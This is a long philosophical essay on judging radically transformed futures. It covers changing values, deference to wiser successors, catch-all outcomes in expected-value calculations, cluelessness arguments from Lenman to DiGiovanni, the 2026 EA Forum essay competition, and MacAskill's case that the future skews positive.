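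Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that Pettigrew's requirements of rationality don't determine how much weight to give present and later values. Pettigrew's character Fernando can commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets once he retires. Pettigrew thinks Fernando may reasonably discount those later wishes because they are so far from his present ones. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will prefer charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks one can reasonably argue that Fernanda's later values should have more weight because they are morally better.

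As Burri says, Pettigrew's theory allows for this. But to use it, Fernanda must be able to tell which of her values are better, and the fact that she holds a value now or will hold it later can't be enough to make it better.

### Values that hold whoever is judging

If some values are correct no matter who is judging, Fernanda can appeal to them. We could also say that a slave-owning society was bad even if almost everyone with a voice in it approved. On this view, either we or the people who don't grieve may be wrong.

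Blackford doubts that the idea of objective values makes sense, because he can't see how a goal could have authority over people regardless of what they want or value. Many philosophers disagree, but a person who believes in such values still has only her present judgment to work out what they are. Her verdict on the world of 2400 will therefore usually be the one she would have reached by consulting her own values.

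But she will treat her horror at that world as evidence that might be misleading, and history gives her reason to suspect that it is. For a very long time, most societies considered slaves and women morally inferior to free, property-owning men. If so many people could be wrong about something so important, we are probably seriously wrong about some things too, so she should want advice from someone wiser.

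### Deferring to wiser successors

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines that humans have learned to run minds on computers and have gradually enlarged them until each one fills a fifty-floor building. Perhaps ten million of these minds then spend a thousand years trying to understand everything they can, including art and philosophy. We should obviously defer to advisers this wise, but Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of doing so.

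In *concrete* deference, we assume that our successors have answered our questions, such as which drugs would cure a cancer or what makes a life go well. In *sublime* deference, we assume that they think about things we can't conceive of and have abandoned some of our questions. Aristotle might have expected us to have a detailed theory of the "vegetative soul" by now, but biologists no longer use the concept. Carlsmith thinks we should defer in both ways. He suspects that our successors will replace questions about consciousness, or about how many people there should be, instead of answering them.

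Concrete deference could help with the case of grief. Suppose we object to the people of 2400 partly because we think nobody can love deeply without being liable to grieve. If they had studied this for centuries and found it false, we would have a reason to think better of their world. We wouldn't have to adopt their values, because we would have learned a fact relevant to our own values.

Treating future people as experts is different from giving weight to their values simply because they hold them, as a weighted average does. Suppose we discovered that they approve of their world only because of a manufacturing fault in their brains. We should then stop treating them as experts, but we might still give weight to their wishes, just as we would let a neighbor enjoy a food however she came to like it.

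Deference has limits in either case. A very intelligent adviser need not care about what is good, as Bostrom pointed out in the 1998 exchange. We also can't consult people who don't exist yet. We can only guess what they would tell us, and we will base that guess largely on what we already believe. Sublime deference is even less help with a choice, because we can't defer to our successors about whether their world is better than ours if they have no use for the concept "better".

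### When our concepts run out

Our successors might drop a question because it has no definite answer. The essay *Arguments for moral indefinability* argues that no ethical theory can resolve every moral dilemma acceptably while also being as simple, precise and free of arbitrary rules as we would like. Our moral intuitions evolved to help our ancestors coordinate, and we have no reason to expect them to give consistent answers about problems on a vastly larger scale. For example, most people think killing children is terrible and not having children is fine. Yet many of them think human extinction would be terrible even if it happened only because nobody had children.

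Many of our concepts are also vague. Nobody can say exactly where tables end and desks begin, or whether a virus is alive. The essay suggests that we will never find precise criteria for contentment or boredom either.

Suppose two posthumans share half their memories and can feel each other's moods. They might have the closest friendship there has ever been, or they might be too nearly one person to count as friends. Our current use of the word "friendship" doesn't seem to settle which. If it doesn't, we can't say whether their world contains more friendship than ours, and more information about them wouldn't help. Even if they have decided to call it friendship, we could just as reasonably decide not to.

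A common suggestion is to ask what an idealized version of yourself would say after long reflection. According to the essay, there is no single such version. You could imagine yourself with all the relevant facts and a century to think, or with twice your intelligence and perfect calm, and these two versions might disagree. Your idealized self might also be persuaded by the arguments for indefinability and tell you to stop looking for a precise answer.

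How worrying this is depends partly on what moral claims are. If moral claims state facts, the question about friendship may have a true answer that our words are too crude to express. If they are more like tastes, the lack of an answer is unsurprising, since we don't expect a simple theory to specify exactly which foods a person enjoys.

Even on the second view, many judgments are safe. A chair that someone eats from may be a borderline case of a table, but a cow is clearly not a table. However we made "contentment" precise, it wouldn't apply to beings who spent their whole lives trying to escape. The essay recommends aiming for a future with "lots of good things" without trying to define the best one. That advice is useful if some things in the future are clearly good or clearly bad, but it gives little guidance about a world in which almost everything is a borderline case.

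### Whether future standards can be foreseen

To judge the future by its own standards, or to give those standards some weight, we need an idea of what they will be. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher proposes to study future values systematically. He notices that people who write about the risks of new technology tend to expect machines to change enormously and values hardly at all.

In Danaher's account, a society can change its values by adding or removing goods, by widening or narrowing the circle of beings that matter, or by ranking them differently. Over the past two centuries, many societies have stopped regarding sex before marriage as bad and have come to treat women as men's moral equals. Fascist movements instead narrowed the circle. New ideas or new material conditions can cause such changes, and the two usually interact. Danaher thinks it is probably no accident that countries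 abolished slavery after the Industrial Revolution began, because machines had taken over some of the work slaves had done.

We can apply this kind of reasoning to some radically transformed futures. If people could easily copy themselves, a candidate could win an election by having her supporters make copies the night before. A democracy would then have to restrict copying or give up the rule of one person, one vote. We can't tell which it would choose, but we can expect its citizens to argue about what political equality means. Danaher is looking for scenarios like this, not exact forecasts. He accepts Karl Popper's argument that nobody can experiment on human history, because it is a single event, and that people may react to a prediction in ways that make it true or false.

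One might object that we are too attached to our own values to imagine others. Psychologists and philosophers have found that readers resist stories that ask them to accept that something wicked is right. Danaher answers that historians and anthropologists regularly describe moral outlooks they don't share. Understanding of this kind is enough to predict what people will value, though we may still not feel the appeal of those values.

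Psychology might also narrow the range of possible values. Danaher mentions a theory that all human moral thinking draws on five or six basic concerns. But a limit set by the human brain applies only to beings with human brains, and people who had edited away grief could presumably edit away a sense of loyalty or fairness too. Predictions based on material conditions, such as the one about copying and elections, should be more reliable after the transition because they don't depend on what posthumans feel.

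We could forecast future values accurately and still not know whether to welcome them. Danaher mentions American judges who have decided cases partly out of a wish to be on the "right side of history". That wish makes sense if later generations will understand justice better than we do, or if their opinions should count now, but not merely because they come later. Danaher says that people who are sure present values are correct should also want to know how values may change, so that they can protect the present ones. Someone who foresaw the end of grief could use the forecast to prepare for it or to prevent it.

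## Expected value when some possibilities cannot be conceived

A radically transformed future may hold things that nobody has thought of, or that nobody alive has the concepts to describe, so we can't list each of them as a separate outcome. The usual remedy is to add a single outcome for everything else, which decision theorists call the catch-all. The credences then add up to 1, but we still have to assign the catch-all a value to calculate the expected value.

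### A row for anything else

As an illustration, suppose life as it is now is worth 0, and the transition could lead to a good future worth 100, a bad one worth −100, or one nobody has thought of.

| Outcome | Value | Credence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 100 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Bad future | −100 | 0.2 | −20 |
| Anything else | *u*, between −100 and 100 | 0.4 | 0.4*u* |

The expected value is 20 + 0.4*u, where u is the average value of the possibilities in the catch-all. It is −20 if they are all as bad as the bad future, 60 if they are all as good as the good one, and below 0 if u is less than −50. So a person who thinks the good future is twice as likely as the bad one can't say whether the transition would improve on life now until they have a view about possibilities they haven't thought of.

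A rough view may be enough. Someone with grounds for thinking that the catch-all averages better than −50 needs no exact figure, and the catch-all matters less if its credence is small. Keep the good future twice as likely as the bad one, and let *c* be the credence in the catch-all. The expected value is then

(1 − *c*) × 100/3 + *cu*

Even if *u* is −100, this is above 0 whenever *c* is below 0.25.

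Any figure for *c* seems hard to justify, though, because we can't count the possibilities we haven't thought of. A record of past surprises would help. If forecasters had listed the possible effects of ten earlier inventions, and four of the inventions had then turned out in a way nobody had listed, 0.4 would be a reasonable first estimate. No such record exists for changes as large as this one.

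The limits of −100 and 100 are assumptions too. Enthusiasts often say that posthuman joys might exceed anything we can imagine. If that justifies raising the upper limit of *u* to 1,000, a pessimist can just as easily drop the lower limit to −1,000, and the expected value could then be anything from −380 to 420.

### Assuming that the unknown cancels out

The easiest assumption is that the unknown good and bad possibilities balance, so that *u* is 0 and the expected value is 20. If we instead left the unknown out of the calculation, we would divide its credence between the two named futures in proportion to their own credences, giving them 2/3 and 1/3, and the expected value would be about 33. That amounts to assuming that the possibilities we haven't thought of are, on average, as good as the ones we have.

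The assumption also depends on where we put zero. Suppose we give a world with no life the value 0 and life now the value 50. The good future is then worth 150 and the bad one −50. If the catch-all averages 0 on this scale, the expected value is 60 − 10 + 0 = 50, so the transition exactly ties with the present, even though the named futures are the same as before. Moving zero made no difference in the earlier example of flourishing and catastrophe, because every outcome there had its own value. Here it matters, because an average of zero for the unknown means "as good as life now" on one scale and "as good as an empty world" on the other. Someone who says that the unknown cancels out has to say around what level it does so, and there is no obvious reason why that level should be the quality of life in the early twenty-first century.

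New discoveries raise another problem. Suppose that researchers think of a possibility worth −100 and assign it a probability of 0.1, taken from the catch-all's 0.4. If they still assume that the rest of the catch-all averages zero, the expected value drops from 20 to 10. To keep it at 20, they would have to assume that the rest averages about +33. They have no reason to believe either assumption.

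In *Cluelessness* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that when we become aware of a new consequence, we should change our view of the ones we still haven't thought of. Discovering a bad consequence might suggest that there are more to find, or it might suggest that people notice dangers first, in which case the remaining consequences are better than we assumed. A commenter, Robi Rahman, called this "great news" because if discoveries show which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni replied that discoveries point in several directions at once and that their overall implication is ambiguous.

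A shift from 20 to 10 can be reasonable, since a weather forecaster also changes an estimate when new readings come in. Someone who expects good and bad surprises to be equally likely and equally large can coherently start from *u* = 0 and move away from it as they learn more, but that starting point is hard to defend.

### From Lenman to Mogensen

The assumption is more plausible in the setting where philosophers first discussed it, which is everyday action. If you hold a door open for a stranger, she may reach home a few seconds later than she otherwise would have. That can affect which child she conceives, and so who that child's descendants are, for as long as there are people. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman used effects of this kind against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. A later online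 essay, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, sets out his argument roughly as follows:

1. We have no idea what the long-term results of our actions will be.
2. So we have no idea what reasons for action consequentialism gives us.
3. An adequate ethical theory must be able to guide us.
4. So consequentialism is not an adequate ethical theory.

The essay disputes step 3 by separating what matters from what we can track. An unforeseeable famine is no less bad for being unforeseeable.

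Most replies to step 2 appeal to expected value. Lenman distinguished an act's visible consequences from its invisible ones, which nobody can know. *The Cluelessness Objection*, on the website utilitarianism.net, uses this distinction in a quick argument that saving a life has positive expected value. If you pull a child out of a river, her descendants may include a tyrant, but they may equally include someone who stops a tyrant. We have no reason to expect the invisible consequences of saving her to be better or worse than those of letting her drown, so we can count the difference between them as zero. That leaves the visible difference, which is the child's life.

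*Clues for Consequentialists* adds the statistical reply that we may have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better results, even if we can't tell how any one act will turn out. Similarly, a casino owner can't predict the next spin of the roulette wheel, but she can be confident that the house will profit over a million spins if she knows that nothing else biases the wheel.

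Often something might. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), separates simple from complex sources of cluelessness. The door and the stranger are a simple case. Any story in which holding the door leads to disaster has a mirror image in which letting it close does, and our evidence favors neither. Greaves defends treating the two as equally likely in cases like this. A case is complex if

- we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of the other,
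- we also have some reasons to think the opposite, and
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

A donation for malaria bed nets seems to fit. Fewer children die, which may make the population larger, or smaller if parents who expect their children to live decide to have fewer. A larger population might produce more inventors or put more pressure on farmland. Researchers could study these tendencies, unlike the effects of a few seconds' delay, so we can't dismiss them by pointing out that the opposite might happen too.

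*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves thinks. The boundary does look blurred, since even holding a door might make people slightly more considerate, and a general rise in consideration would have long-run effects.

A person facing a complex case may be unable to settle on one probability. An imprecise credence represents this with a set of probability functions, each of which is a reasonable way to fill in the numbers. In the three-outcome example, one function might set the catch-all's average value at −80 and another at +30, giving expected values of −12 and 32. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* combines imprecise credences with the maximality rule, which permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every function in the set.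 Mogensen argues that, on these assumptions, it is hard to justify many of the priorities of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. He concludes that we lack a compelling decision theory that fits a long-term perspective without understating the depth of our uncertainty.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

A further problem is unawareness, which means that some relevant possibilities haven't occurred to us at all. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson examine how people should reason when they know they are unaware of something. They favor looking at how the surprises turned out in similar past decisions. If the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies had averaged −60 on our scale, for example, we could put −60 in the catch-all, and the expected value of the transition would be −4.

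This gives the unknown a value that isn't arbitrary, and it may work quite well for a new pesticide. For the transition, it is unclear which past decisions count as similar. The surprises look mostly good if we choose vaccines and electric light, but mostly bad if we choose leaded petrol and asbestos. People also notice some kinds of surprise more than others, so even a long list might mislead us.

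In a 2021 talk, Joe Roussos applied the problem to longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the far future are especially important. A charity evaluator that measures health over the next few years in one population can usually tolerate unawareness, since few of the things it hasn't thought of would change its results. Longtermists care about so many more consequences that the largest may well be ones nobody has thought of. Roussos also noted that people who recommend a catch-all rarely explain how to value what is in it.

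Greaves and MacAskill, who defend longtermism, raise the worry themselves. In their example, a medieval longtermist might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without considering that hastening the scientific revolution could be far more valuable. They answer that failing to think of a possibility is like lacking any other information. More information might have changed the decision, but what is rational to do depends on the information you have. This answer defends the medieval longtermist well against the charge of irrationality. It helps less with finding the value of *u*, because it assumes that the person already has an assessment to act on.

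### DiGiovanni's argument

In a series of posts in 2025, DiGiovanni argued that unawareness leaves us with no impartial reason, on balance, to prefer any act to any other. An impartial reason here is one that counts everyone the act affects, however far away or far in the future they are. In the 2026 restatement, he says that we "c-prefer" one act to another if our reason for preferring it is an impartial comparison of the two acts' possible consequences. The argument has three premises:

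1. To be justified in c-preferring A to B, it isn't enough that A looks good by some rule of thumb. We must in some sense "expect" that an idealized version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument for expecting our idealized selves to rate A higher than B, lower than B or equal to it. In that case, we shouldn't make up exact values or force ourselves to give a best guess.
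3. Our understanding of the consequences of any two acts is in fact that coarse.

It follows that we are never justified in c-preferring one act to another.

Even the possibilities we can name are coarse. "A superintelligence takes over" covers worlds full of contented machines, worlds full of suffering ones and worlds with no minds at all. "Good future" in the three-outcome example is equally vague. If its value could reasonably be anything from 40 to 160, the expected value of the transition runs from −44 to 84 instead of from −20 to 60. Shrinking the catch-all wouldn't remove this extra spread.

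In the 2025 posts, he tries the argument out on research into AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they don't share their developers' goals. He sorts the long-run future into four broad outcomes, guesses how much the research would change the probability of each, and assigns each a range of values. Here are two of his calculations, which differ in a single figure:

| Long-run outcome | Change in probability | Value, first version | Value, second version |
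|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI settles space | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans settle space | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

With the other figures fixed, the research does harm overall whenever a future run by benevolent humans is worth less than 1.42, or about twice as much as one run by rogue AI. The result therefore doesn't require the benevolent human future to be worth less than a third of the rogue AI one, which many readers will find implausible. This is because the research lowers the probability of the rogue AI future by two percentage points but raises that of the benevolent human future by only one. Nearly all the rest goes to "anything else", which is worth 0 in both versions, though he estimates that it could be worth anything from −0.2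 to 1.5.

When whether an act's value is positive or negative depends on numbers that nobody can justify, DiGiovanni thinks that learning of a small extra benefit should leave us as undecided as before, so he doesn't call the act neutral. In the same way, adding one more pleasant afternoon didn't settle the comparison between a human life and a posthuman one.

Applied carelessly, this reasoning would also undermine everyday decisions such as eating a sandwich, which might have effects nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni answers that when our goals are local, such as feeding ourselves, we understand the relevant mechanisms well and have a long record of success. He thinks our record with impartial goals is worse, because people keep finding considerations that reverse their earlier judgments. For example, early warnings about dangerous AI may have encouraged people to found the companies that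 are now building it. Campaigns that publicize the intelligence of farm animals may lead people to eat a larger number of smaller animals instead.

This record is rather selective, since a list of reversals leaves out the judgments that have held up. It supports some humility about big plans for the future, but it is much less clear whether it supports the claim that *every* comparison of acts fails.

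DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. Honesty, compassion and care for particular people can still guide us, because they don't require adding up all the consequences of an act.

### Common replies

One natural reply is that we have to choose something, since even refusing to act is a choice and in effect a bet on one option. DiGiovanni accepts that we must choose but denies that this gives us an impartial reason to choose one option over another. He seems to be right, since the person facing the sealed door could go through or stay without any belief about which was better.

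Another reply is that people who use exact probabilities make better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni suspects this argument is circular, because it depends on how we define "better decisions". If we mean better average results over a precise distribution of decision problems, the argument already relies on the kind of precision it is meant to support. A defender might point to forecasting competitions, where careful people predict political events noticeably better than chance without modeling every cause. If unaided judgment can do that, it might also be slightly better than chance at telling which acts are best overall, and even that would be enough to rank them.

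He answers that we have never been able to check any judgment about total consequences against the truth. Political forecasters, by contrast, predict roughly familiar kinds of events and find out fairly soon whether they were right. Forecasters with excellent records have given estimates of the risk from AI that differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate. His answer is strong when applied to posthumans but weaker for the next few years, which still resemble the past in many ways.

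A bolder reply is that some acts are so obviously better than others, impartially speaking, that any argument to the contrary must contain a mistake. DiGiovanni says that we can't see which of two acts has the better total consequences the way we can see that one man is taller than another. A judgment about the total depends on the parts, so if we don't know the parts, our confidence in the total is suspect. But he claims that *no* impartial comparison is justified, so one clear exception would refute him. Suppose you knew that pressing a button would create a million creatures in constant agony for a year and have no other effects. We could surely c-prefer leaving it alone. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Jim Buhler defends the possibility of such exceptions, at least in contrived situations, and asks when our understanding of a decision is too coarse for us to trust our best guess.

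According to DiGiovanni, we are clueless about which of two acts is better when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The button example avoids this problem because we stipulated the details. We can't be sure that real acts have no other effects, so the example refutes only a version of his conclusion that covers all possible acts. He is more guarded in the comments, where he says that we are "probably" clueless about any two acts at present, and that with much more evidence and better concepts we might be able to compare some of them.

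### The 2026 competition

In June 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, invited people to attack the argument or to say what an impartial altruist should do if it succeeds. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered prizes for the best essays and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional one. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who had worked with DiGiovanni on related papers. One reader wondered whether an author should judge criticism of his own work. Aldred, one of the organizers, agreed that the arrangement wasn't ideal and said he had tried to recruit other experts.

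Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that 76 essays came in. Elliott Thornley won first prize, and Magnus Vinding and a writer using the name Impartial Partially shared second. Nobody won the $50,000, because the judges said the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds. Given who the judges were, this is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

Thornley's main argument grants all three premises and denies that the conclusion follows. Take a claim about which you are so ignorant that your credence in it could reasonably be anything from almost 0 to almost 1. You have three options:

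- save 100 people if the claim is true
- save 100 people if the claim is false
- save one person for certain

Neither of the bets is better than the sure thing on every reasonable credence. If your credence in the claim were 0.005, for instance, betting that it is true would save only half a person in expectation. But you could also toss a fair coin to decide which bet to take. If *p* is your credence in the claim, the coin toss saves

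0.5 × 100*p* + 0.5 × 100(1 − *p*) = 50

people in expectation, whatever *p* is. So you are justified in c-preferring the coin toss to saving one person, even though you know nothing about the claim.

More generally, under standard assumptions, if an act isn't best on any reasonable probability function, some random mixture of other acts beats it on all of them. Thornley thinks many real acts are like this. Reflection alone could hardly convince you that giving $5 to a charity is better than giving either $4.99 or $5.01, so the $5 gift seems never to be best. This is less convincing than the coin example, because if a cent makes no difference, the three gifts tie, and an act that ties for best is still one of the best.

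Thornley recommends choosing an act that is uniquely best on at least one reasonable function. In his comments for Aldred and Tremlett, Clifton calls this a "very thin form of support". Staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one function and terrible on another that favors resigning to campaign for a pause. Clifton's complaint is fair, but Thornley has shown that we can firmly judge a combination of two bets even when we are deeply ignorant about each. The coin example works because the bets are mirror images, so whatever makes one bad makes the other good. It is much harder to find two policies for the far future that we know are related in that way.

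Vinding rejects the all-or-nothing standard under which a single dissenting probability function blocks a verdict. He proposes degrees of justification instead. One measure he considers divides the distance between the midpoints of two ranges of expected value by the sum of their half-widths. In the three-outcome example, the transition's range has a midpoint of 20 and a half-width of 40, while life now is worth exactly 0, so the transition scores 20/40 = 0.5.

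That midpoint is the same figure we got by assuming that the unknown cancels out, and it depends on where the range ends. If the worst unknown possibilities were worth −300 instead of −100, the range would run from −100 to 60, its midpoint would be −20, and the score would fall to −0.25. Clifton objects that we can't locate the ends of such ranges even roughly, so we can't tell whether the score is positive. In the comments on *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding replies that a graded measure will still leave far fewer cases undecided than an all-or-nothing rule. He thinks the arguments for building up knowledge and resources are strong enough to give a verdict. DiGiovanni answers there that any particular way of doing so could have large side effects that we know very little about.

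"Impartial Partially" defends a form of bracketing, in which we set aside the consequences about which we are clueless and decide based on the others. This changes how we choose, but the value of the consequences we set aside remains unknown.

The simplest response came from a reader called Arepo, who commented on Tremlett and Aldred's announcement that he was happy to count genuine unknowns as zero until he learned more. DiGiovanni denied that ignorance justifies giving the good and bad possibilities equal weight. Arepo's approach has much to recommend it as a practical policy, but whether it is reasonable depends on what the zero represents.

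### Ranking acts and ranking futures

When we compare two acts, the unknown cancels out if it adds the same amount to the value of each, because it then contributes zero to the difference between them. In the three-outcome example, suppose that a safety measure worth 5 would prevent an accident during the transition and change nothing afterwards. The transition is worth 25 + 0.4*u* with the measure and 20 + 0.4*u* without it. We should take the measure whatever *u* is, so we can rank these acts without knowing whether the future will be better than the present.

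DiGiovanni would reply that real acts are rarely so simple. Suppose instead that a treaty to slow the transition lowers the credence in the bad future from 0.2 to 0.1 and in the good future from 0.4 to 0.35. The catch-all's credence rises to 0.55, because a slower transition leaves more time for things nobody has thought of. The expected value is 25 + 0.55*u* with the treaty and 20 + 0.4*u* without it, so the treaty is better only if *u* is above about −33. If the treaty also changes what is in the catch-all, we need two unknown values instead of one.

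Comparing the future with life now is different because the value of life now contains no *u*, so *u* doesn't cancel. The symmetry that made it reasonable to ignore the stranger's unknown descendants is missing here, so we need to know roughly how good the unknown part is. Imagining another act with the opposite effects doesn't help us estimate that.

However, we don't need to know what our acts will do to judge whether the future will be better than the present. Suppose life now has a value of zero, and every reasonable way of filling in the unknown makes the future worth between 30 and 90 under one policy and between 20 and 80 under another. If the better policy depends on how we fill in the unknown, we can't rank the two, but the future is better than the present under both. So a person could accept DiGiovanni's conclusion about acts and still consistently believe that the future will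 be better than life now, or that it will be worse. They would need a range that lies entirely on one side of zero, and his point about coarse descriptions makes such a range hard to get.

Deciding whether to go through with the transition means comparing two acts, and the alternative has a catch-all too, because a world without the transition would also change in unforeseen ways. Suppose that without the transition, our credence is 0.8 that life stays about as good as now and 0.2 that something unforeseen happens, again worth anything from −100 to 100. Staying as we are then has an expected value between −20 and 20. If the two unknowns can vary independently, the expected value of the transition could be anywhere from 40 lower to 80 higher than that of staying as we are.

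## What supports claims about the value of the very long run

If the value of the long run could be anywhere from far below zero to far above it, only evidence about the long run can narrow that range. The evidence needed depends on the claim.

Someone who forecasts that people a million years from now will have good lives needs evidence of what will happen, as well as a standard for judging it. A conditional claim, such as "if our successors are conscious, free and rarely in pain, their world will be better than ours", requires a bridge premise and a reason to think that nothing else about that world would cancel the gain. The person making it needn't think the condition is likely, and the claim could be true even if our successors turn out to be unconscious machines.

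Some claims combine a condition with a forecast. MacAskill separates the chance that we get through this century without losing nearly everything of value from the value we can expect if we do, measured as a share of the best feasible future. Suppose the chance is 80% and the expected value is 10%. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. The 10% is conditional on survival, but it is otherwise a forecast, since it averages over everything survivors might do.

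A more modest claim is that one course keeps more possibilities open than another. MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society could steer itself to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Someone can support a claim like this without knowing what that future would look like, but they need evidence about which changes people could later reverse and how well those people would choose.

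Suppose one policy fixes the value of the future at 10. Another lets later generations choose between 10 and an alternative that is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100. If they can find out the alternative's value before choosing, the second policy has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. If they choose by tossing a coin, its expected value is only 5. So even the modest claim that it is valuable to keep options open depends on a forecast of how later generations will choose.

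### What people aim at

People often do good for its own sake, but hardly anyone does harm except by mistake or as a side effect of pursuing something else. In a 2022 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, MacAskill used this asymmetry to argue that the value of the future skews positive. He can tell a fairly believable story in which people deal with the main dangers, deliberate for a long time and then try to create the best world they can. He finds it much harder to believe a story in which everyone decides together to create the worst one.

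A few altruists might be enough to improve a mostly selfish world. In one of MacAskill's examples, some people want great monuments to themselves and plan to create workers to build them. Others care about the workers and offer a deal in which the workers are happy. With advanced technology, the first group would give up very little by accepting, so they would probably agree.

MacAskill calls the argument "very powerful", but he also says that all the arguments on this question are "pretty weak as far as evidence goes". One weakness is that it compares only the best and worst futures. The result also depends on how much weight each gets. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that bads such as suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. If the weight is ten, a happy future contributes more to the expected value only if it is more than ten times as likely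 as an equally large and intense future of suffering.

Side effects can also be enormous. Factory farms kill more than 70 billion land animals a year, although almost nobody wants the animals to suffer. MacAskill answers that animals can't control their circumstances, whereas he expects most beings in the distant future to be agents who can. Life has generally improved for such agents since the Industrial Revolution. His answer is reasonable if nobody creates large numbers of minds that can feel but can't choose, but an engineer who wanted obedient digital workers would have a motive to create them.

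An agnostic can accept everything MacAskill says about people's aims today and still deny that it is much evidence about the world a million years from now. Kindness to strangers depends on brains that evolved in particular conditions, and our descendants may redesign theirs. Suppose people make themselves less anxious, and this also makes them slightly more impulsive. The next generation then chooses its own changes more impulsively. After a few hundred rounds, people's present intentions may be a poor guide to the result.

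A small risk in each generation adds up. If good intentions have a 99% chance of surviving each generation, and never return once lost, they have about a 37% chance of lasting a hundred generations and a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand. The real chance could be much higher, since people who value kindness have a reason to protect it when they redesign themselves. The agnostic has shown only that we can't infer later intentions from ours, not that later intentions will be bad.

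The argument from aims is therefore strongest for futures in which minds stay much as they are, or in which people settle the most important questions early. In the first case, though, the future may not be radically transformed, and in the second, people might make a mistake that nobody can later correct.

### Whether reflection would bring agreement

Good intentions would be more reassuring if careful thought led people to agree about what is good. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), an essay in the same series as "No Easy Eutopia", Moorhouse and MacAskill say they think it unlikely, even in good conditions, that most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes a future valuable and want to act on it.

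People agree about a good deal, but perhaps only because they have not yet had to choose between their deeper values. Almost everyone wants health and wealth, which are useful for nearly any other purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of desires will want to create very different lives. The first might favor a uniform state of bliss with hardly any desires. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whatever their directions, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

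Past moral progress doesn't settle the matter either, because we judge it by the values it gave us. Some of that progress also happened because mistreated people protested and went on strike. Chickens can't do this, and neither could digital minds whose designers had made them unable to complain.

Forethought's main argument applies whether or not there is a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. If there is, it will probably seem strange to most people, who might learn it without caring, or avoid learning it because they don't want to change. If there isn't, nothing leads people with different starting points towards the same view. Even two people who agree that only happiness matters might disagree about which experiences are happiest and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently.

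The second half of this argument seems stronger than the first. The full truth about value might be strange, but part of it could be as familiar as the badness of pain, which already motivates people. That motivation would make a terrible future less likely, but it wouldn't be enough to make a near-best one likely.

Moorhouse and MacAskill have more hope for compromise. If most people wanted an ordinary utopia and a few wanted as much happiness as possible, the first group could have the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy we can reach, and each would get almost everything it wanted. Compromise is harder between groups that want the same resources for different purposes. Two people who care only about worship, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

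Bargaining also makes threats possible. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her what she wants, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat to show that she is serious. This is a problem for the argument from aims, because it means a future could contain a lot of deliberate cruelty even if no one in it valued suffering.

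MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if we survive, was less than 1% of what it could be. His estimate rose to nearly 10% after he encountered some of the essay's arguments, then fell to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. An estimate that can grow about tenfold without new observations is not very firm. It also leaves open whether the future will be better than the present.

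### Extrapolating from human progress

Optimists can also argue from history. People live longer than they used to, fewer children die of infectious diseases, and many societies now give moral consideration to groups they once excluded. If these trends continue, the long-run future will be very good.

The trend looks less clear if we count other animals. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill estimated very roughly that fish account for about 80% of all the years lived by vertebrates, amphibians and reptiles for nearly all the rest, and humans for less than a thousandth of a percent. So whether life has been good so far depends mainly on what it is like to be a fish, which he thinks is probably close to neutral. He guesses that the world is getting better overall, but finds the trend for animals unclear.

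Even for humans, there is little evidence about whether lives are good on the whole. MacAskill describes a survey, which may not be representative, in which 16% of American respondents said their lives contained more suffering than happiness, while about 40% said the opposite. In India, which is much poorer, only 9% reported more suffering than happiness. Wealth is therefore a doubtful measure of whether lives are getting better.

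Trends can also be extrapolated only so far. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint on whether the long-run future has positive value, notes that population and climate projections rarely go beyond about a century. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts declined toward chance about five years out. The preprint infers that even the best forecasters' accuracy would probably fall to chance within a century.

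That inference goes beyond the data. Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, notes that the accuracy of Tetlock's experts fell toward chance but stayed significantly above it, and that there seems to be no collection of forecasts looking more than a century ahead from which to draw conclusions. Broad features of the future may also be easier to predict than political events. Still, extending a two-hundred-year trend across a million years means relying on it far outside the conditions in which it has been observed.

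### Wider and gloomier comparisons

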